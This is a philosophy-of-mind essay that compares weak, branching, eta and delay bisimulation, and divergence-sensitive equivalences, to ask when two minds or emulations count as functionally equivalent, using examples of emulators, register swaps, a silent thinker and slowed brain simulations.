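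The two are weakly bisimilar, because we can pair states with the same number, and also q5 with p2 and q6 with p4. Only the step from q0 to q5 needs care, and the smaller process matches it with p0 –a→ p1 –τ→ p2. This match fails for branching bisimulation, which requires the state reached directly by a to match q5. The only state that a reaches directly is p1, where he can still say no.

In the smaller process, but not the larger one, every yes comes from a person who was undecided after hearing the question. A functionalist who preferred bisimulation to trace equivalence because it took account of indecision should therefore be wary of weak bisimulation. The sentence "Whatever happens, he will at some point be able to say no" is also true only of the smaller process. *Branching Time and Abstraction* cites Susanne Graf and Joseph Sifakis for the general result that no modal logic with an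 operator for "eventually" can match weak bisimilarity on every pair of processes.

Branching bisimulation also suits the functionalist habit of defining a state by its causes as well as its effects. Suppose the attacker in the bisimulation game may retrace steps as well as make new ones. She moves from q0 to q5, and the defender replies by going through p1 to p2. She then retraces the silent step from p2 to p1. No silent step leads into q5, so the defender has to stay at q5, and he loses when she performs c from p1. Allowing players to retrace steps makes no difference to ordinary bisimulation, but it turns weak bisimulation into branching bisimulation.

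Another advantage concerns grain. Van Glabbeek (1990), in *Comparative Concurrency Semantics and Refinement of Actions*, reports that for systems without parallel parts, branching bisimilarity survives the replacement of an action by a more detailed process, and weak bisimilarity doesn't. We can see this by splitting a into a₁, hearing the first half of the question, and a₂, hearing the rest:

```
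a₁.a₂.(τ.b+c)
a₁.a₂.(τ.b+c) + a₁.a₂.b
```

In the larger process, a person may already be bound to say yes after hearing the first half of the question. In the smaller one, he can still say no after hearing all of it, and no silent step between the halves could rule out that answer. The refined processes are therefore not even weakly bisimilar. Someone who used weak bisimulation to compare two minds could judge them equivalent, then have to reverse that judgment when a psychologist described the same events in more detail.

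### Silent steps in van Glabbeek's second survey

Two further relations lie between weak and branching bisimulation. Eta bisimulation keeps the condition on the state before the visible step but drops the one on the state directly after it, so it equates the two processes above. Delay bisimulation drops the condition on the state before the step instead. It equates τ.b + c with τ.b + b + c, although a person who fits the second process can say "yes" while "no" is still possible, and one who fits the first must rule out "no" before saying "yes".

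```
        branching bisimulation
           /            \
         eta           delay
           \            /
         weak bisimulation
                 |
            weak traces
```

Weak traces are ordinary traces with the silent steps deleted. In *The Linear Time – Branching Time Spectrum II* (1993), van Glabbeek extended his classification to systems with silent steps. The relations are ordered mainly by how much branching structure they preserve, from weak traces up to branching bisimulation. They also differ in how they treat divergence, the ability to perform silent steps forever, so one relation from the original spectrum can have several counterparts in the extended one.

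### A silent first step can remove an option

Weak bisimilarity is not always a congruence. The processes τ.a and a are weakly bisimilar, and indeed branching bisimilar, because a silent step that leads only to a does not change what can happen. But τ.a + b and a + b are not weakly bisimilar. If a is accepting an invitation and b is declining it, τ.a + b can silently become a, after which declining is impossible. The process a + b has no silent step, so it can match this step only by staying where it is, with declining still possible.

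The usual repair adds a condition on first steps. Two processes p and q are rooted weakly bisimilar if, for every first step p –α→ p′, silent or visible, there are states such that

q ⇒ q₁ –α→ q₂ ⇒ q′

with p′ weakly bisimilar to q′, and the same holds with p and q exchanged. The partner must now match a silent first step with at least one silent step of its own, so τ.a and a no longer count as equivalent. Later silent steps are still free, and c.τ.a remains equivalent to c.a. For branching bisimulation, the corresponding repair requires each first step to match a single step with the same label.

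To see why this works for choice, suppose that p and q meet the condition and we add the same alternative r to both. If p + r begins with a step of p, q has a matching step, and if it begins with a step of r, q + r can take the same step. Either way, the first step settles the choice, and plain weak bisimilarity is enough from then on.

A functionalist who replaces neurons one at a time needs the repair to weak bisimilarity if a brain contains races in which the first circuit to make any internal move shuts down its rival. She could do without it if the parts simply ran side by side, because weak bisimilarity is already a congruence for parts combined that way. In a race, one circuit's silent step affects another circuit, even though nobody outside the brain can see the step. Whether a step is silent depends on where we draw the boundary, since a step hidden from outside the person may not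 be hidden from outside the part.

### An emulator's extra steps

An emulator, a program that makes one machine behave like another, may need hundreds of its own instructions for each instruction it emulates. Engineers have good reason to disregard these extra instructions. As van Glabbeek explains in his thesis, an implementation often does much more than its specification describes, but the extra activity can consist entirely of internal actions that don't interest the user.

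Chalmers takes a similar attitude to computations in general. He asks whether a Turing machine that writes a symbol and moves its head has made one transition or two, and he thinks little depends on the answer. In *Defining causal isomorphism*, a participant imagines running a conscious program inside rule 110, a very simple grid of cells that can imitate any computer. The method known at the time of the dispute that prompted the example slowed the program exponentially, but the participant felt strongly that the program would still be conscious. That is only an intuition, but I suspect most functionalists share it. If overhead alone could change a mind, moving an emulated brain to a processor with a different instruction set might change its experience, even though every emulated neuron behaved exactly as before.

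In the simplest emulation cases, a functionalist doesn't have to choose between the four kinds of bisimulation in the diagram. *Branching Time and Abstraction* states that all four agree whenever one of the two systems has no silent steps. So if p is weakly bisimilar to q, and neither q nor any state it can reach has silent steps, then p and q are also bisimilar in the other three senses.

1. If p silently becomes p₁, then q can respond only by staying put, so p₁ matches q too.
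2. If q –a→ q′, then p ⇒ p₁ –a→ p₂ ⇒ p₃ for some p₃ that matches q′. By step 1, p₁ still matches q.
3. Since p₁ matches q, there is a step q –a→ q″ such that p₂ matches q″. By step 1 again, p₃ matches q″ as well as q′. So q′ and q″ are bisimilar, and p₂ matches q′.

The states just before and just after the visible step therefore match as branching bisimulation requires. Steps that begin on p's side are easier to match, because q has no silent steps to insert. *Branching Time and Abstraction* adds that every case study in protocol verification known at the time was of this kind. Two emulators of the same machine also match each other, since each is branching bisimilar to the machine.

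The result depends on describing the emulated machine as having no silent steps. This is reasonable for a processor whose manual lists its instructions, but less so for a brain that we describe only by its inputs and outputs, because most of its activity is then silent.

Miłkowski's *Beyond Formal Structure* (2011) gives a reason not to disregard the emulator. He imagines his Linux laptop emulating an old Macintosh that runs an ancient version of WordPerfect. The laptop has its own causal dynamics. For example, its emulator can break, which can't happen on a real Macintosh because it has no emulator. He also describes a steel-and-rubber Turing machine whose worn-out head tears the paper tape. An abstract description of the computation can't predict the tear, and Miłkowski thinks such breakdowns matter because researchers learn how a brain works partly from what happens when it is damaged.

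He is right that an explanation of the laptop has to mention the emulator, but it doesn't follow that the emulator's steps would affect the experience of an emulated mind. If breakdowns count as visible actions, the laptop and the Macintosh don't even have the same traces, but neither do two people who are prone to different kinds of stroke. A functionalist who wants her principle to apply to anyone has to compare systems in normal operation, and she can do this for emulators too.

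### Swapping two bits one at a time

Emulators can also pass through intermediate states between the steps of the machine they emulate. Suppose a parallel machine has two binary registers, x and y, and swaps their values whenever it receives the signal "go". It moves from (0,1) to (1,0) in a single step. A serial emulator can change only one register at a time, so it saves x in a scratch register, copies y into x, and then copies the saved value into y. On the way from (0,1) to (1,0), it passes through (1,1).

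Let P0 and P1 be the states of the parallel machine with (x, y) equal to (0,1) and (1,0). The emulator has eight states.

| Emulator state | x, y | What happens next | Matching parallel state |
|---|---|---|---|
| E0 | 0, 1 | "go" leads to E1 | P0 |
| E1 | 0, 1 | τ: save x | P1 |
| E2 | 0, 1 | τ: copy y into x | P1 |
| E3 | 1, 1 | τ: copy the saved value into y | P1 |
| E4 | 1, 0 | "go" leads to E5 | P1 |
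| E5 | 1, 0 | τ: save x | P0 |
| E6 | 1, 0 | τ: copy y into x | P0 |
| E7 | 0, 0 | τ: copy the saved value into y, back to E0 | P0 |

We first assume that the emulator shows its registers only at the end of a cycle, in E0 and E4. If we again treat each reading as an action, the pairing in the last column is a branching bisimulation. For example, P1 can show (1,0), and E1 can do the same after three silent steps, all within the group of states that match P1. Oddly, E1 and E2 match P1 although their registers still hold the old values, because under this interface the match depends on where the cycle will end.

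If an observer can read the registers at any moment, she may find (1,1) in the emulator after "go", which she could never find in the parallel machine. The two machines no longer have the same weak traces, so no relation in the diagram equates them, although all that has changed is when readings count.

Chalmers faces the same choice, although he does not discuss a case like this one. His definition requires that if a physical state corresponds to a formal state, it reliably leads to a physical state that corresponds to the next formal state. In E3 the registers hold (1,1). If we map them directly to the formal state (1,1), a swap should leave them unchanged, but the emulator goes to (1,0). To count the emulator as an implementation, he would have to map only the states at the ends of cycles, or let the mapping depend on the scratch register and the program's place in the cycle. He has a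 reason to want one of these options, because he expects experience to survive when one tiny worker, or "demon", takes over the jobs of all the neurons, and that demon presumably has to update many simulated neurons one after another.

He could defend the choice by pointing out that no emulated part responds to the value (1,1). If a third register copied x in the middle of a cycle, the emulator would produce wrong results, and an engineer would call that a bug. A workable rule for emulators is therefore to hide a passing state if nothing in the emulated organization depends on it. This rule assumes that the emulated organization is the one that matters for experience. The laptop's next instruction does depend on how far the cycle has got, so someone who cares about the laptop's own organization should not hide the state.

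### The silent thinker

The same tolerance has an unwelcome result for private thought. Let d be a process that can only perform silent steps for ever, and let h be a process that has halted:

```
silent loop      d –τ→ d
halted system    h
```

They are both weakly and branching bisimilar, since h can match every step of d by staying where it is. The same argument works for any system whose steps are all silent, however complicated. A thinker who never acts or responds to anything is therefore equivalent to an inert object under both relations, whether she is proving theorems or remembering her childhood.

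This doesn't apply to ordinary daydreamers. A woman who would look up if somebody called her name can perform visible actions, so she doesn't match a halted system. The case would be much easier to create with a computer. If an engineer disconnected all the inputs and outputs of a running brain emulation, the emulation would match a stopped computer. The invariance principle for weak bisimulation implies that the two have the same experience. A functionalist who thinks the connected emulation is conscious and the stopped computer isn't would have to say that disconnecting the cables ends the emulation's experience at once, although every emulated neuron keeps firing.

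Process theorists can separate the loop from the halted system by taking account of divergence, most simply by requiring that if one of two matching states can go on silently for ever, so can the other. D'Argenio and Hermanns, with a co-author, gave sound and complete axioms for a range of weak bisimulations that treat divergence differently. Requiring matching divergence also separates an answer b from a process s that can either perform b or take a silent step back to itself. Standard weak bisimulation equates them, so someone who might put off answering for ever matches someone who is certain to answer if nothing prevents it. A behaviourist who defined pain by a guaranteed groan would want to distinguish the two. Engineers often don't, because a program that resends a lost message until it arrives has the same kind of loop, and if each attempt has some fixed chance of success, the probability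 of failing for ever is zero.

An equivalence that is sensitive to divergence distinguishes the silent thinker from a stone, but not from any other system that can only perform silent steps and never stops, such as a one-state loop. Pairing every state of one system with every state of the other meets every requirement, because all of these states can go on silently forever and none can do anything visible.

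Even ordinary bisimulation, which treats τ as a label like any other, would equate them, just as it matched Putnam's rock to an automaton when every step was labelled "tick". So the trouble with the silent thinker can't come only from the permission to skip silent steps. It remains when we count each step, because all her thoughts have the same label, whether they are about a theorem or a memory.

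The trouble also arises for thoughts that end. Suppose that a state s has only one possible step, a silent one to s′. Then s and s′ are branching bisimilar, because whatever s′ can do, s can do after a step that closes off nothing. A chain of forced silent steps therefore makes no difference to branching bisimilarity, however long it is. The woman who spent an hour testing a number before saying "zero" matches someone who says it immediately, provided that nothing else could have happened at the interface during the hour. But if she silently chooses between two answers in a fraction of a second, that step counts because it removes an option. Whether a step removes an option is a strange test of whether a person experiences it, though it is a sensible test of whether a protocol engineer should record it.

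### Making thoughts visible

A functionalist can reply that we shouldn't have hidden the thinker's thoughts. If some internal states bear on experience, we can add readings of them to the interface. A step that changes a reading then shows up in the comparison, and the thinker no longer matches the one-state loop.

This works for the thinker but can spoil the comparison for the emulator. The table shows what happens under a divergence-sensitive branching bisimulation if the thinker is an emulated mind whose registers change from cycle to cycle.

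| What the interface shows | Silent thinker and one-state loop | Parallel machine and serial emulator |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs only | match | match |
| Registers at the end of each cycle as well | do not match | match |
| Registers at every moment as well | do not match | do not match |

A functionalist who wants to distinguish the thinker from the loop, but not the emulator from the machine it emulates, needs the middle row. This position is consistent and probably closest to what most functionalists have in mind. But it requires deciding when a reading counts as well as which readings to take. An emulation's states are available only at the end of each cycle, while a brain's states are available at every moment and no clock divides them into cycles. To compare the two, somebody has to decide which moments in the brain correspond to the ends of the emulator's cycles.

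The reply also requires us to know which states are relevant to experience. It would be circular to expose a state only to ensure that the thinker counts as conscious, and Shagrir made the same objection about choosing how to group a brain's states. A theory of consciousness can supply an independent reason. On global workspace theory, for instance, we should expose what is available to many processes across the brain and may hide the work done inside any one of them. We would therefore hide an emulator's scratch register unless the emulated processes could use its contents.

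Given such a theory, the choice between weak and branching bisimulation matters less, just as adding labels reduced the differences among the stricter relations. It still matters for steps that remain hidden. If the theory makes what a person says and sees observable, but not whether she has made up her mind, weak bisimulation equates someone who is always briefly undecided with someone who sometimes isn't.

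### How long the steps take

Counting silent steps doesn't measure time, since one step can last an hour and a million can together last a second. None of these relations takes duration into account. Van Glabbeek says that his thesis has "completely neglected" the real-time aspects of systems. A functionalist who adopts one of his relations therefore also ignores timing, unless she includes a clock in the interface.

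Miłkowski thinks the omission is serious for the study of the mind. The standard definition of a Turing machine doesn't specify how long a step takes, but psychologists test many of their hypotheses by measuring reaction times. His example is research on mental rotation, in which people judge whether two shapes are the same when one has been turned. He adds that a serial and a parallel process can compute the same function, so researchers need to know about the underlying machinery to tell which one a person uses. He concludes that a good theory of implementation should cover timing.

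Timing is therefore evidence about how a mind is organized, but whether it also affects experience is a separate question. A longer reaction time may show that a person went through more intermediate states, which could affect her experience even if the delay itself did not. An emulator could go through the same states a thousand times more slowly, and someone who knew its speed could correct for that when interpreting its reaction times.

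Duration matters when a system has to respond to surroundings that change at their own pace. Suppose the interface includes the ticks t of an outside clock. A person who hears a question a and gives the answer b before the next tick has the trace ab. A slow emulator has the trace atttb but not ab, so the two aren't even weakly trace equivalent. Anyone who thinks that experience depends on keeping up with the surroundings can express this view by adding the clock to the interface. But if the surroundings slow down with the emulator, as they do when a computer simulates both, the emulated clock ticks and the emulated answer keep their order, and the difference appears only on a clock outside the simulation.

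Chalmers does not address speed directly in *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*. He lists changes that preserve what he calls causal topology, the pattern of interaction among a system's parts, such as moving the system, stretching or shrinking it, and replacing its parts or the links between them. He doesn't mention slowing it down, but he includes any other change that preserves the pattern of interaction, and a uniform slowdown seems to do so. He also discusses whether time in the brain is continuous, and he thinks a description in discrete steps can capture everything important. But this concerns how finely to divide time, and a description can divide it finely without specifying how long each step lasts.

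Chalmers's use of a single demon suggests that he must accept very large slowdowns. If the demon updated one neuron a second, a single pass through some 86 billion neurons would take about 2,700 years. At a thousand passes for each simulated second, one second of the simulated person's life would take 2.7 million years. Chalmers doesn't mention this, and his argument gives him no obvious reason to object to it. If the person had a headache, she would have no way to notice that it lasted unusually long, because every process she could use to measure it, including her memory and her sense of time, would be slowed by the same factor. Many people will still find this hard to believe.

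Slowing down only some of the parts changes how they interact. A real neuron can respond to the absence of a signal as well as to its arrival, so a chip that delivers the right spike too late may cause its neighbours to behave differently. A replacement chip in a living brain must therefore finish its silent steps by a deadline. An emulation of the whole brain has no such deadline if its simulated surroundings wait for it.
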